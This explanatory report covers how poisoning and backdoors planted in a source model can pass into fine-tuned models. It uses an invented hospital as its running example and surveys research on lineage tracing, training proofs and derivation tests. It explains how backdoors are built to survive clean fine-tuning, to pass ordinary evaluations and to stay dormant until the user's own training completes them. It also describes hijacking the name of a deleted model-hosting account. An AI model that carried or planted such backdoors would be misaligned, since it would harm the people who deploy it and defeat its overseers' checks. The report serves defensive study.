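# Hidden poisoning in transfer learning: what a fine-tuned model inherits from a source model whose training data is unknown

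## What a fine-tuned model inherits and why its maker cannot see it

Transfer learning takes a machine-learning model trained for one task, called the source model, and adapts it to another task, producing a derived model. Much of today's AI is built this way, because adapting a capable model costs far less than training one from nothing. *Anatomy of a Machine Learning Ecosystem* (2025) traced 1.86 million models on Hugging Face, the main public site for sharing models, and found large family trees of source and derived models. A derived model inherits much of its source's ability, but it can also inherit faults, including ones that someone planted on purpose. The people who adapt a source model have usually never seen the data it was trained on.

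The running example is an invented hospital that wants software to read radiologists' free-text reports and mark the ones that describe bleeding in the brain. Using a commercial model on a remote server would mean sending patient data outside the building, paying a fee per query and accepting changes in the model's behaviour from one release to the next. So the hospital's engineers download an open-weight model, which anyone may copy and run, and train it further on the hospital's own records, which are accurate and untampered. This practice is ordinary. Mansuri, Mehta and colleagues (2026), in *Comparison of techniques for fine-tuning open-weight models for entity extraction*, did nearly this at Emory University with Google's Gemma-3-12B. University Hospital Bonn runs downloaded models as a permanent service for more than 10,000 employees, according to *Secure On-Premise Deployment of Open-Weights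 Large Language Models in Radiology* (2026).

### From source model to derived model

A neural network passes its input through layers of arithmetic, and its weights are the numbers that determine this arithmetic. Gemma-3-12B has about twelve billion of them. Developers set the weights in stages. In pretraining, the network predicts each next word or word fragment in an enormous body of text, much of it from the web. After each batch of predictions, an algorithm adjusts the weights to make the right answers more probable. In post-training, developers turn the network into an assistant or agent using example answers, human preferences and reinforcement learning. NIST (2025), the US government's standards institute, points out that different organisations often carry out different stages.

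Fine-tuning continues this process on new data, starting from the existing weights. The hospital could freeze everything except the last layer. The rest of the network then acts as a fixed feature extractor, which converts each report into a list of numbers, and the hospital trains only the small classifier that takes those numbers as input. At the other extreme it could let every weight move. Between the two lie adapters, small additions that the hospital trains while the original weights stay put. The commonest kind is LoRA, short for low-rank adaptation. Take a weight matrix W with d rows and k columns. LoRA freezes W and trains two thin matrices, B with r columns and A with r rows, so that the layer computes with

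W′ = W + BA.

If d and k are both 4,096 and r is 16, W holds about 16.8 million numbers, while B and A together hold 131,072, less than 1% as many. After training, engineers can permanently add BA to W, as *Mitigating hallucinations in healthcare LLMs with granular fact-checking and domain-specific adaptation* (2025) describes for a model that writes discharge summaries. The finished file then contains only the sums, without showing how much of each came from fine-tuning.

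How little a model need change in order to improve is clear from a benchmark by Zhang, Guo and Gong (2026), in *Locally Deployable Small Language Models for Emergency Department Decision Support*. One of their models, Qwen3-4B, assigned the right triage level to 48% of emergency patients as downloaded. Prefix tuning, which adds some trainable vectors and alters no original weight, raised this to 64%. LoRA reached 66% and full fine-tuning 65%. So a model can become much better at the hospital's task while every number that the source's developer put there remains in place. Câmara (2026), in *Inherited Weights*, lists what comes along: the source's knowledge, its way of cutting text into pieces, its associations, its licence, and a remainder under the heading "what cannot be seen". (Câmara sells a competing kind of model, but the list is fair.)

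Distillation passes on a model's behaviour without its weights. Engineers train one model, the student, on the outputs of another, the teacher. In the Emory project, OpenAI's GPT-4o labelled 2,000 real reports by the stage of bleeding they described, and the team fine-tuned Gemma on those labels. The Emory model therefore has two source models, Gemma for its weights and GPT-4o for its training labels. On 100 reports that radiologists had labelled by hand, the student scored 0.845 on macro-F1, an accuracy measure that runs from 0 to 1, compared with 0.850 for its teacher and 0.667 for Gemma before fine-tuning. Student and teacher both did badly on chronic bleeds, scoring 0.462 and 0.480. But only six test reports contained a chronic bleed, and every other model in the study struggled with them too, so this may just be a hard category.

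### Weak spots, poison and malware

Some inherited faults are weaknesses that nobody planted but that ordinary training left behind, and an attacker can exploit them by changing only the input. An adversarial example is an input with a small, deliberate change that makes a network get it wrong. The chatbot counterpart is a jailbreak prompt, worded so that the model produces material its developer trained it to refuse. The best-known remedy is adversarial training, in which developers add adversarial examples, with their correct labels, to the training data. According to NIST, this is expensive and usually reduces accuracy on clean data somewhat. Adversarial examples made for one model often work on another, a tendency called transferability. This matters to the hospital because anyone can download the same source model and test attacks on it first.

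In poisoning, by contrast, an attacker sabotages the model itself by altering its training data or weights so that it misbehaves later. If the misbehaviour appears only under a particular condition, the model has a backdoor, and the condition is its trigger, which may be a string of characters, a patch in an image or a topic. *Dataset Security for Machine Learning* (Goldblum, Tsipras and colleagues, 2020) describes an early demonstration in which a small yellow sticker made an image classifier label a stop sign as a speed-limit sign. The basic method is to add the trigger to some of the training images and give them all the same false label. Nothing else in the images accounts for that label, so the network learns to rely on the trigger, which then also works on new images.

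The usual measure of a backdoor is its attack success rate, the share of triggered tests in which the hidden behaviour appears. This rate means little without the number of answers sampled per test. If the behaviour appears in one triggered answer out of ten, a tester who samples one answer per test will report 10%, while a tester who samples ten and counts any hit will report about 65%, since 1 − 0.9¹⁰ ≈ 0.65.

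An attacker can poison a model through its training data or by changing its weights directly. Alber, Yang and Alyakin (2025), in *Medical large language models are vulnerable to data-poisoning attacks*, planted false medical statements in a popular training dataset, and even a small amount produced harmful models. *Medical large language models are susceptible to targeted misinformation attacks* reports that changing 1.1% of a finished model's weights, without altering the training data, was enough to implant false biomedical facts, while performance on other biomedical tasks held up.

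A downloaded model may also carry ordinary malware, code packed into the file that runs as soon as a computer loads it. Microsoft treats this as a separate problem and recommends malware scanning as the first defence. The SafeTensors file format also helps against malware, but as *From AI-Generated Content to Agentic Action* (2026) notes, it does nothing about malicious behaviour in the model. In this report, hidden poisoning means altered data and altered weights, not malicious code, which belongs to conventional computer security.

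### Why a clean test score says little

Suppose the hospital's source model has a backdoor. Fine-tuning on clean records may or may not remove it. In early work on image classifiers, full fine-tuning virtually eliminated simple backdoors, but attackers have since built sturdier ones. The hospital can test the finished model on reports it has held back, which would reveal poisoning that degrades the model's performance in general. A backdoor can pass this test because its designer wants the model to behave normally whenever the trigger is absent. *Patronus* (2025), a paper on defending against such attacks, includes this aim in its definition of the attacker, whose compromised model must keep high scores on standard benchmarks to get past a user who checks performance.

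In *MetaBackdoor* (2026), the experimenters fine-tuned a backdoored language model on clean data for an unrelated task, sorting news articles. The hidden behaviour still appeared in about 40% of triggered tests. Accuracy on the news task was 91.55%, against 91.68% for a model fine-tuned the same way from a clean source, a gap too small to prompt an investigation.

Could the hospital hit the trigger by luck? Let the trigger occur in a fraction p of ordinary inputs, and let the test set hold n inputs drawn at random. The chance that at least one contains the trigger is

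1 − (1 − p)ⁿ,

which is close to np when np is small. With p at one in ten million and n at 10,000, the chance is 0.1%. With a test set of 100 reports, the size Emory used, it is one in 100,000. For a 95% chance of meeting the trigger even once, the hospital would need about 30 million reports. The same sum explains why clean fine-tuning so rarely corrects a backdoor directly. Among 2,000 training reports the trigger has a 0.02% chance of turning up, so the training algorithm almost never processes a case in which the hidden behaviour would count as an error.

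The rate of one in ten million is an assumption, and an attacker might choose a more common trigger. Even then, the overall score would be a poor way to detect the poisoning. If one report in a thousand contained the trigger, a 10,000-item test would include about ten, and ten extra wrong answers would lower accuracy by 0.1 percentage points. The sampling error of such a test is about 0.3 points for a model that is right 90% of the time. To detect the poisoning, someone would have to read the individual failures and notice what they had in common.

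Poisoning that needs no trigger is somewhat easier to catch. *Adversarial prompt and fine-tuning attacks threaten medical large language models* used standard sets of medical questions to compare versions of GPT-4o fine-tuned on clean and on poisoned examples. In some pairs the poisoned model did as well as the clean one or slightly better, but the version poisoned on drug questions scored 61.2% on PubMedQA, a set of questions from the medical literature, while the clean version scored 67.7%. That gap is about three times the sampling error, so the paper slightly overstates the likeness when it describes the scores as similar. A hospital that has downloaded a single model could not detect such a gap, because it has no clean version to compare.

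### File, lineage and training data

If testing cannot show whether the model is poisoned, the hospital can investigate the model's provenance, the record of where it came from and who changed it. The hospital might want to know which file it has, which models that file descends from, and what data those models learned from, and it would have to find out each separately because one answer does not supply the next.

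Even getting the right file takes some care, because a model's name does not identify it. Unit 42, Palo Alto Networks' security research group, found that when an organisation deleted its Hugging Face account, anybody could register the abandoned name. The researchers registered one such name and uploaded their own model, which Google's Vertex AI service deployed in place of the original. Google has since begun daily scans for orphaned models. The hospital can protect itself by requesting an exact version, or by computing a hash, a short fingerprint that changes if any part of the file changes. A digital signature also identifies the signer. Sigstore's *Taming the Wild West of ML* announces a tool that lets a hospital confirm that its file is the one a given developer signed, but the signature will still be valid if the weights were poisoned before signing. The same announcement describes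 trusted records of datasets and of the training process as a future step.

Lineage is harder to trace, because a model file holds the final weights and no reliable history of how they were produced. Google (2025) calls models "an uninspectable collection of weights". The hospital can read only what the uploader chose to write down. In *Permissive-Washing in the Open AI Supply Chain*, Jewitt, Rajbahadur and colleagues (2026) collected the descriptions of all 1,922,385 models on Hugging Face in August 2025 and kept the models that at least one user had "liked". They then added those models' ancestors by following the base models named in the descriptions, a method that misses any parent the uploader left out. Of the resulting 152,246 models, they could link only 39,942, about a quarter, to an identifiable training dataset.

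Even if the hospital knew its model's complete lineage, back to a famous company's flagship model, it probably still would not know what the training data was. *Economies of Open Intelligence* (Longpre, Akiki and colleagues, 2025) found that models with disclosed training data accounted for 79.3% of Hugging Face downloads in 2022 and 39% in 2025. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025), which grades large developers out of 100, reports that the average score fell from 58 to 40 in a year, and that training data is among the subjects companies disclose least about. Developers that release their models' weights can also rank low. Alibaba, DeepSeek and Meta, which all offer models the hospital could download, are in the bottom half of the index, according to its website, Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025).

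Knowing what data a model was trained on does not guarantee that the model file is safe either. A developer might publish a clean dataset, and someone else might edit 1.1% of the model's weights and upload the altered copy with the original documentation.

### Routes of inheritance

The most direct route is through the weights. The fault is already in the source file when the hospital downloads it, and any part that the hospital's training leaves intact stays in the derived model. A model can inherit backdoors this way, whether they came from poisoned web text or edited weights, as well as susceptibility to jailbreak prompts. Someone who knew the trigger could at least demonstrate the backdoor in the source model before any fine-tuning began.

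An attacker can hide a backdoor even from a user who knows the trigger by leaving the backdoor unfinished. The source model then behaves properly when the trigger is present, and the user's own training moves the weights into the state in which the backdoor works. If the hospital tested the downloaded model with exactly the right trigger, it would find nothing wrong, and the fault would appear only in the model it fine-tuned.

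A model can also pick up traits without any shared file, by training on data that another model wrote, sometimes data with no apparent connection to the trait. Hospital projects routinely use model-written data. The emergency records that Zhang and colleagues used lacked specialist referrals, so the team had Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 derive them from the diagnoses. The team used these labels both to train the small models and to grade them, so any systematic error in the labels would have passed into the models and counted as correct in the test. Emory's radiologists labelled their test reports themselves, which guards against this. Even so, a family tree that recorded only where the weights came from would list Gemma as the Emory model's parent and omit GPT-4o.

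## Tracing a model's sources through its published documents

The Emory team wrote in its paper that GPT-4o had labelled the training reports. A reader can therefore record GPT-4o as one of the model's sources, then search OpenAI's publications for GPT-4o's own sources. Adhikesaven, Sun and Min (2026), in *Which Models Are Our Models Built On?*, automated this kind of search. Their system, ModSleuth, uses an AI agent to search the public documents of a model release and build a graph of the models and datasets behind it. They tried it on four releases with unusually full documentation: Olmo 3 and DR Tulu from the Allen Institute for AI (Ai2), Nemotron 3 Super from NVIDIA, and SmolLM3 from Hugging Face.

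### From documents to a graph

ModSleuth first collects the official sources for a release: technical reports, code repositories, announcements, and the descriptive pages known as model cards and dataset cards. It leaves out third-party accounts. It then sorts the material into batches, such as everything about one training stage, because all of it together would be too long for the agent (Anthropic's Claude Code) to handle.

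The agent first copies each mention of a model or dataset exactly as written, along with the supporting passage. It then works out which mentions refer to the same thing, which proved harder than extracting the text. A paper may refer to "Olmo 3 32B" when Ai2 has released several models that fit, including Olmo-3-1125-32B and Olmo-3-32B-Think. Datasets are at least as hard to identify. For example, the agent needs metadata from other repositories to establish that infiwebmath-3plus derives from FineMath, a collection of mathematical web pages.

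ModSleuth places each mention of a model in an "identity lattice", a set of increasingly exact descriptions that runs from the model family, through size and training stage, to a particular release with its own web address. A vague mention keeps its vague description until another document identifies the model more exactly. If ModSleuth instead merged all the Olmo mentions, it could attach a link to the wrong model, and if it kept every spelling separate, the graph would break into disconnected pieces.

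On a second pass, the agent rereads each batch and proposes links. For each link, it names an upstream and a downstream artefact, describes in free text what the first contributed to the second, and cites the evidence. ModSleuth rejects links that lack evidence and merges those that describe the same relationship. If sources contradict each other, it passes the case to an audit stage and, if the audit doesn't resolve it, to a person. It then repeats the process with the models and datasets it has just found as new targets.

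The graph holds two kinds of dependency. A direct dependency is a model or dataset that affected the target's training or weights. Examples include the model that supplied the starting weights and any model that wrote training examples, converted scanned pages into text or chose which web pages to keep. The rule is recursive, so the data that trained the page-choosing model is also a direct dependency. An indirect dependency influenced the developers' decisions without being used in training, such as a model they used to grade experimental versions of their own. Comparisons and passing citations are not dependencies.

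### From SmolLM3 back to Llama

Suppose the hospital's engineers had picked SmolLM3 as their source model and wanted to trace its sources. The SmolLM3 card lists FineMath among the pretraining sources. The FineMath card describes how its makers used a classifier to filter mathematical pages from the web. The classifier's own card shows that it learned from ratings that Meta's Llama-3-70B-Instruct gave pages for their educational value. Llama's ratings therefore helped determine which pages SmolLM3 trained on, but the SmolLM3 card does not name Llama as a source.

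Llama has little influence along this path, because it only rated pages and none of its weights went into SmolLM3. Still, anyone who could skew the ratings would gain some control over which pages SmolLM3 learned from. Adhikesaven and colleagues raise the chain because Llama 3's licence forbids using its outputs to improve other language models. They leave open whether the ban covers such ratings.

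Meta described Llama 3 in a technical report but did not release the training data, so engineers who traced their model to Llama 3 would be unable to inspect that data.

### What the graphs contained

Across the four releases, ModSleuth recovered 1,060 links that an automated checker verified against public sources. GPT-5.5 Pro, the best of the general-purpose systems that attempted the same task from a single prompt, recovered 314. For each release, the table gives the number of verified links ModSleuth recovered, the highest score from a single-prompt system, and the length in hops of the longest dependency chain.

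| Release | Best single-prompt system | ModSleuth | Longest chain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Olmo 3 | 91 | 305 | 8 |
| Nemotron 3 Super | 156 | 613 | 5 |
| DR Tulu | 46 | 44 | 2 |
| SmolLM3 | 77 | 98 | 3 |

ModSleuth has a large advantage when a model's development process involved many artefacts. On DR Tulu, which has only 17 known upstream artefacts, a single prompt to GPT-5.5 Pro did slightly better than ModSleuth.

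These figures count what ModSleuth got right, but the share it found of everything there was to find is unknown. The team tried to build a complete graph by hand to check against, but it was still incomplete after many hours on a single model. The paper acknowledges that the checker and the extraction agent may share blind spots, since both were Claude models. The comparison also doesn't test steering a general-purpose agent over several rounds, which is probably how an expert would work.

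The pooled investigations found 1,654 verified links upstream of the four releases. Only 28 of them, under 2%, pass on weights, so a family tree of weights alone would miss nearly all of the links. Another 350 are operations on the training data, such as writing, filtering or rewriting it, usually by another model. For each release, between 75% and 82% of the links lead outside the organisation that made it.

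Reading the model cards would not have been enough either. Of the 9,112 links in the full graph, verified or not, 7.3% were supported only by Hugging Face cards and 33.1% by more than one type of source, so at most about 40% of the links could have been found in the cards. Another 23.5% were supported only by training code and scripts.

The team discussed its findings with people who had built the models and reports that these developers had not known about several of the dependencies. DR Tulu shows how easily this can happen. The main paper attributes the training data to OpenAI models, while an appendix mentions further data from ScholarQA, an Ai2 tool for answering questions from scientific literature. ScholarQA's code calls Claude Sonnet 3.7 by default, so ModSleuth records Claude as an upstream model. That is probably right, but someone could have changed the default for the run that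 produced the data.

The files a developer releases may also differ from the ones that trained the model. Ai2 published a dataset for reproducing one of its Olmo 3 models and later replaced some of the PDF documents in it with a removal notice. Someone searching the current copy for a poisoned document could miss one that the model learned from. NVIDIA's published reinforcement-learning data for Nemotron contains placeholder rows that users must fill by running a script that fetches the missing material from elsewhere.

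### Cards, bills of materials and signatures

ModSleuth can find only declared dependencies, so its graph is a lower bound on the real one. An attacker will not declare a poisoned dataset. Secrecy also makes a model look simpler than it is, since a developer who publishes nothing will appear to have depended on nothing. For this reason, Adhikesaven and colleagues caution against comparing models.

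Most developers disclose far less than these four. Casper, O'Brien and colleagues (2026), in *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management*, went through the documentation of ten widely downloaded model families released in 2025. None of it mentioned any technical safeguard for provenance, such as a watermark in the weights or a proof of training. (The developers may have used such safeguards without writing about them.)

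A model card shows what the developer was willing to state publicly. No one checks it before publication, but it has some value because others can later hold the developer accountable for false statements. Many models have no card. *Quality Assessment of Public Summary of Training Content for GPAI models* (Blankvoort, Pandit and Gahntz, 2026) cites an analysis of Hugging Face by Weixin Liang and colleagues that found cards for only 44.2% of models.

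A bill of materials, an idea borrowed from software security, makes the same kind of statement machine-readable. It lists a model's components, ideally with the exact version and hash of each. If SmolLM3, FineMath and the classifier all came with one, much of ModSleuth's work on names would be unnecessary, and Ai2's altered dataset would no longer match its recorded hash. But a bill of materials doesn't include components that its author left out or didn't know about.

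A digital signature identifies a file's publisher but does not show what data a model was trained on. If Hugging Face signed both SmolLM3 and FineMath, the hospital could be sure that it had the genuine files, but it would still have to trust Hugging Face's claim that FineMath was used to train SmolLM3.

### Disclosure by law

Part of this disclosure is now compulsory in the European Union. Article 53(1)(d) of the AI Act requires anyone who places a general-purpose AI model on the EU market to publish a summary of its training content, even if the model is free and open-source. Under the European Commission's *Explanatory Notice and Template for the Public Summary of Training Content* (2025), developers must name the large public datasets they used and describe what they scraped from the web, listing the top 10% of domains by volume of content (smaller companies can list fewer). If they trained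 on text from another company's model, they must name that model. They need not give the exact mix of sources, and they can describe a private dataset in general terms if its existence is not public knowledge.

The Commission designed the template mainly to help copyright holders and others enforce their legal rights, and it is poorly suited to finding poison. A planted page could be on a listed domain without any sign of it in the summary, or on a domain too small to be listed. The template probably would not have revealed Llama's part in SmolLM3 either, because it covers models that generated training data, and Llama only rated pages for a filter. The AI Office, which supervises compliance, can fine a company up to 3% of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, but it will not check whether a model's training included any particular content.

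A company that modifies someone else's model and becomes legally responsible for the result has to describe only the data it added and name the model it started from. This leaves a gap unless the original developer has also published a summary. When Blankvoort and colleagues searched in January 2026, they found five summaries, including one for Microsoft's Phi-4 that did not carry the official title. OpenAI, Google, Anthropic, Meta, Mistral and xAI had published none.

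One of the five was for Bielik, a Polish model fine-tuned from a Mistral model. It scored 88% for transparency, but a reader would have found no summary for the Mistral model. SmolLM3's summary, which scored 82.5%, similarly gives no details of the earlier model that SmolLM3 was built on. The assessors deducted nothing for this omission because they were unsure what the law required.

That search took place before the AI Office could enforce the duty, which has applied to new models since 2 August 2025. Enforcement began a year later, and models already on the market when the duty took effect have until August 2027 to comply. More summaries should appear, but they will still be the developers' own accounts.

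### Proving what a model learned from

A developer's account would be more useful if an outsider could check it against the weights. In principle, the outsider could repeat the training and compare the results, but that takes as much compute as the original run, and even a faithful repeat gives slightly different weights because of small differences between hardware runs. *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla? (2023)* describes an earlier scheme, proof-of-learning, that takes less compute to verify. The trainer saves the training data in order, along with copies of the weights, called checkpoints, at regular intervals. A verifier then reruns a few of the segments between checkpoints and checks whether each one ends close to the next saved checkpoint.

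Choi, Shavit and Duvenaud (2023), in *Tools for Verifying Neural Models' Training Data*, adapted this to the question of which data a model had learned from, under the name proof-of-training-data. They added a cheaper test that relies on memorisation. Just after a language model trains on a passage, it predicts that passage better than comparable text it has not seen, and the advantage then fades. Let L(d, W) be the model's prediction error on passage d when its weights are W. The memorisation of d is

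M(d, W) = (average L on held-out text) − L(d, W).

If the trainer used d between two checkpoints, M should jump from the first to the second. The verifier can look for these jumps in a small sample of the declared data without retraining anything.

A dishonest trainer might try to construct a second, innocent-looking dataset that fits the same checkpoints. To prevent this, the scheme computes the random seed from a hash of the dataset. The seed determines the starting weights and the order of the data, so if the trainer alters even one bit, the order changes completely and the jumps no longer line up. In experiments on a 124-million-parameter version of GPT-2, the new tests sampled 1% of the data and used about 1.3% of the original training compute. They detected transcripts with invented checkpoints and runs that had skipped some of the declared data.

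Data that the trainer secretly added is much harder to catch, because the verifier can test for memorisation only in passages it knows about. Rerunning a segment will reveal a large addition, such as 5% extra computer code, if the verifier picks the right segment. But Choi and colleagues say their method cannot detect small additions or inserted backdoors. It also does not apply to reinforcement learning, where the data is generated during training.

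Liu and Sharma (2026) addressed this weakness in *Training Witnesses*. Their program runs alongside training and logs every update, with short fingerprints of the data used and of the weights before and after. It signs the entries in a chain, so changing any of them later would invalidate the log. It also replays a random sample of the updates, 1% in the main experiments, to check that the declared data produces the recorded change. On language models with 100 million to 2 billion parameters, the system almost always detected secret additions to the data that were large enough, according to earlier research, to poison a model. In the largest test, training took at most 19% longer.

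Those additions were spread evenly over the run, which suits the defender. If the program replays a fraction q of the updates and an attacker tampers with k of them, the chance that it replays at least one bad update is

1 − (1 − q)ᵏ.

With q at 1%, an attacker who tampers with 300 updates has a 95% chance of being detected, while one who tampers with ten has a chance of just under 10%. The published detection rates do not measure whether poisoning confined to ten updates would last through the rest of training.

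Liu and Sharma assume that the trainer cannot forge or alter the logging program, even though it runs on the trainer's own machines. The log also has to start from a known set of weights, which are random numbers for a model trained from scratch and the source model's weights for a derived model. The hospital could therefore use such a log to prove exactly what it had added to SmolLM3, but not what it had inherited.

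Zero-knowledge proofs would reduce the need for trust by letting a trainer prove that it carried out a calculation correctly while keeping the data and weights private. The computing time is becoming manageable for fine-tuning. Xia, Xu and Wang (2026), in *Infrastructure for Verifiable AI*, report that proving a single LoRA step takes two to four minutes for models of 3 to 13 billion parameters, about a thousand times as long as the step itself. At that rate, a run of 1,000 steps would take about one and a half to three days. *Verifiable Fine-Tuning for LLMs* (2025) sets out a proof of this type that fails if the trainer swaps in a sample from outside an approved dataset, but this guarantee, too, covers only the fine-tuning.

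Casper and colleagues call zero-knowledge proofs for training runs at the scale of pretraining computationally prohibitive. *zkLLMPoT* (Liang, Guo and colleagues, 2026) cites a system that needs about 15 minutes for each training step of VGG-11, an image classifier that is tiny by current standards. It proposes instead that the trainer commit to the finished weights, an auditor then choose test passages, and the trainer prove how well those weights perform on them. For a model with 13 billion parameters, proving the main operations took 131 seconds. This makes the test score trustworthy, but a backdoored model could still score well, just as it could in the hospital's own tests.

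None of these methods helps much with a model already in circulation unless its developer kept the right records. Choi and colleagues could run their tests on the Pythia models because EleutherAI, which made them, had published both the checkpoints and the exact order of the training data. The hospital is unlikely to have such records for its own source model.

A valid proof would not guarantee that the data is safe, either. A developer who unknowingly scraped a planted web page could honestly prove that the model was trained on the declared dataset, which includes that page. Once somebody discovered the page, anyone could use such proofs to establish which models had trained on it.

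## Testing whether one model was derived from another

Suppose a vendor offers the hospital a model for reading radiology reports and claims to have trained it from scratch. There is no training log, and the model card doesn't name a source model. The hospital's engineers suspect that it is a fine-tuned copy of a free model such as Gemma. They may be able to tell, because fine-tuning usually changes a model only a little, so a derived model still resembles its source in both its answers and its weights. But unrelated models that learned from similar web text also resemble one another, so it is hard to decide how much resemblance is enough to show that one model was derived from another.

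### Comparing answers

*Model Provenance Testing for Large Language Models* (Nikolić, Baluta and Saxena, 2025) introduces a test for people who can send a model prompts but cannot see inside it. The tester sends the same random prompts to the suspected derivative, a candidate parent and several control models, which do similar work to the candidate but are not ancestors of the suspected derivative. The tester avoids openings such as "To be or not to", which almost any model would complete the same way, and compares only the first token (a word or word fragment) of each answer.

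Let μ be the share of prompts on which the suspect and the candidate produce the same token, and μᵢ the share on which the suspect and control i do. For each control, the null hypothesis is

μ ≤ μᵢ,

meaning that the suspect agrees with the candidate no more than it agrees with that control. A z-test, a standard way to compare two proportions, turns the observed gap into a p-value, the probability of a gap at least that large if the two rates were really equal. The tester names the candidate as the parent only if it can reject the null hypothesis for every control.

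Making more comparisons makes it more likely that at least one will look significant by chance. The test therefore applies the Holm–Bonferroni correction, which keeps the chance of any false rejection at or below 5%. With m controls, it sorts the p-values from smallest to largest and requires the smallest to be at most 0.05/m, the next at most 0.05/(m − 1), and so on up to 0.05 for the largest.

Here is an example with invented agreement rates, in which the hospital sends 1,000 prompts and uses three controls.

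| Compared with the suspect | Agreement (invented) | p-value | Must not exceed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma, the candidate | 46% | – | – |
| Control A | 31% | below 0.000001 | 0.017 |
| Control B | 35% | below 0.000001 | 0.025 |
| Control C | 41% | 0.012 | 0.05 |

All three comparisons pass, so the test identifies Gemma as the parent. If control C had agreed with the suspect 43% of the time, its p-value would have been about 0.09 and the test would have been inconclusive. But with 3,000 prompts, the same three-percentage-point gap would give a p-value of about 0.01, and the test would identify Gemma as the parent.

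That is not always an improvement. Only the choice of prompts is random here, so a low p-value shows that the suspect agrees with Gemma more than with the controls, but not why. Two medical models might agree just because they learned from the same textbooks, and with enough prompts even a slight tendency to agree becomes statistically significant. The hospital should therefore include other medical models among its controls.

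Nikolić and colleagues tried the test on over 600 models from Hugging Face, with 30 million to 4 billion parameters. In the main experiments, the tester had to pick the parent from a list of pretrained models. With 3,000 prompts, 90 to 95% of the parents the test identified were correct (precision), and it found the parent of 80 to 90% of the derived models (recall). Precision was about 95% with up to 1,000 prompts and declined with more, for the reason just given. Recall could hardly have been higher, because the true parent was the most similar model on the list in only 93% of cases in one benchmark and 89% in the other.

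The test's accuracy depended heavily on the controls. When the experimenters used only four, chosen at random, precision fell to 55% among general-purpose models and below 10% in a more varied collection that included medical and coding models. The experimenters also assumed that nobody was trying to evade the test. A vendor who expected it could alter the model's outputs to look less like Gemma's, a problem the paper leaves unsolved.

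Gemma's developer could run a test with firmer statistics. Memorisation of training text fades as training continues, so a derivative should assign slightly higher probabilities to text from late in its source's training than to text from early on. Because the training data was in random order, an unrelated model should not show this pattern. *Blackbox Model Provenance via Palimpsestic Membership Inference* (2025) applied this test to more than 40 fine-tuned versions of Pythia and OLMo models. In all but six cases, the p-value was around one in a hundred million or lower. The hospital could run the test only if the developer had published the training data in order, as EleutherAI did for Pythia.

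### Matching hidden units

If the vendor hands over the weights, much stronger evidence is available. *Independence Tests for Language Models* (Zhu, Ahmed and colleagues, 2025) tests the null hypothesis that two models started from separately drawn random weights. The randomness in the test comes from how those starting weights were drawn.

Each layer of a network contains thousands of hidden units, and their order is arbitrary. Swapping two units, along with their connections, does not change the network's outputs. Ordinary fine-tuning adjusts the units but does not reorder them. The test pairs up the most similar units in the two models and checks whether paired units occupy the same positions. In independent models, they should do so only by chance. With five units, a random pairing has a 1 in 120 chance of putting all five in the right place, and the chance is far smaller for a layer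 of Llama 3.1-8B, which has 14,336 units. Unlike the test based on answers, this test gives exact p-values whatever data the models learned from.

Zhu and colleagues tried this on 21 public models that share the architecture of Llama-7B, which gave 210 pairs. The p-values were very small for all 69 related pairs. One of the related models was Llemma, a mathematics model descended from Llama 2 through training on a further 750 billion tokens, more than a third as many as Llama 2 was trained on. The test also linked Miqu-70B, a leaked model from Mistral, to Llama 2-70B.

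A dishonest vendor could defeat this version by shuffling the hidden units after fine-tuning, which leaves the model's answers unchanged. The paper's second test accounts for such shuffling. In Llama-style models, each hidden unit has two sets of incoming weights, called the gate and the up projection, and as far as anyone knows, a shuffle must move both together to preserve the outputs. The test therefore pairs the two models' units once by their gate signals and once by their up signals, then checks whether the pairings agree. Its results are not guaranteed to be valid p-values, but they behaved like p-values on 141 independent model pairs and were close to zero for every related pair. The test still worked after the experimenters retrained a whole layer from scratch, and it also matched layers of Llama 3.2-3B to the layers of Llama 3.1-8B from which Meta had cut them down.

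But two models can count as "independent" in these tests even if they were trained on the same data. To check for false alarms, the team trained two OLMo models on the same dataset using different random numbers, and the tests correctly treated them as unrelated. If that dataset had contained a poisoned page, both models would have learned from it.

*Who Built This Model?* (Chen, Shang and Liu, 2026) presents a method that detects some of these looser relationships. It compares how the overall size of the weights changes from layer to layer in each model. On more than 110 pairs, the method distinguished between models with independent origins, models of different sizes in the same series, and models with a common base. Alibaba's Qwen2.5 and Qwen3 models, which belong to different generations, scored 0.479 on average, between the scores for unrelated models and those for models in the same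 series. The hospital could learn from such a score that two models may share training data even though neither inherited the other's weights.

Models with a common base all score close to 1 on this measure, so Chen and colleagues add a second one that compares the main directions in which each layer's weights act. The second score fell from 0.976 to 0.889 as they fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B on a larger share of one dataset, but it was only 0.208 for Qwen3-4B and its official assistant version. Heavy post-training can therefore produce a low score, so a low score doesn't prove that two models have separate origins.

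### Rebuilding a family tree

Knowing that two models are related does not show which came first. The test by Zhu and colleagues cannot distinguish a parent and child from two children of the same parent. *Attesting Model Lineage by Consisted Knowledge Evolution with Fine-Tuning Trajectory* (Shang, Li and colleagues, 2026) partly solves this problem by using both weights and answers. The method subtracts the child's weights from the parent's, builds a third model from the difference, and checks whether the behaviour of the child and the third model together accounts for the parent's. In tests on image classifiers, parents typically scored 0.83 to 0.88 and grandparents 0.54 to 0.57. For language models, the method detected 97% of related pairs in a Llama family and 99% in a Qwen family, with false-alarm rates of 2% and 1%. It first has to learn from pairs whose relationship is already known.

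Ogawa, Yamabe and colleagues (2026), in *Reconstructing LLM Lineage Trees via Fine-Tuning Path Inference*, try to recover a whole family tree of models, including which model in each linked pair was derived from the other. They don't need the models' weights, only the probabilities that each model assigns to given answers, which some commercial services supply. Fine-tuning a model on a task makes the right answers to that task more probable, and models derived from it inherit the gain.

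Take a base model, a mathematics model made from it, and a third model made by fine-tuning the mathematics model on translation. Again with invented numbers, suppose the third model gains 0.8 on translation over the mathematics model and nothing on mathematics. Over the base, it gains 0.8 on translation and 0.9 on mathematics. A true parent should differ from its child by a gain on one task only, so the score for a proposed link is

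largest gain − the greater of (second-largest gain, largest loss).

The link from the mathematics model to the third model scores 0.8. The link from the base to the third model skips a generation, so it scores 0.9 − 0.8 = 0.1. Reversing the true link turns the gain into a loss and gives −0.8. The method, TRACE-Edge, then picks the tree with the highest total score.

On 25 purpose-built trees of seven or nine models, the method identified the right parent for 74% of models with the actual fine-tuning examples. With other examples of the same tasks, accuracy dropped to 56%, compared with 51% for a simpler method based on matching answers. On the trees grown from Llama-3.1-8B, accuracy was only 23%, worse than the 33% from labeling every model a direct child of the base. The method also had the base model and a complete list of the tasks, and no model was missing from the trees. The hospital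 could hardly count on any of these conditions with an uncooperative vendor.

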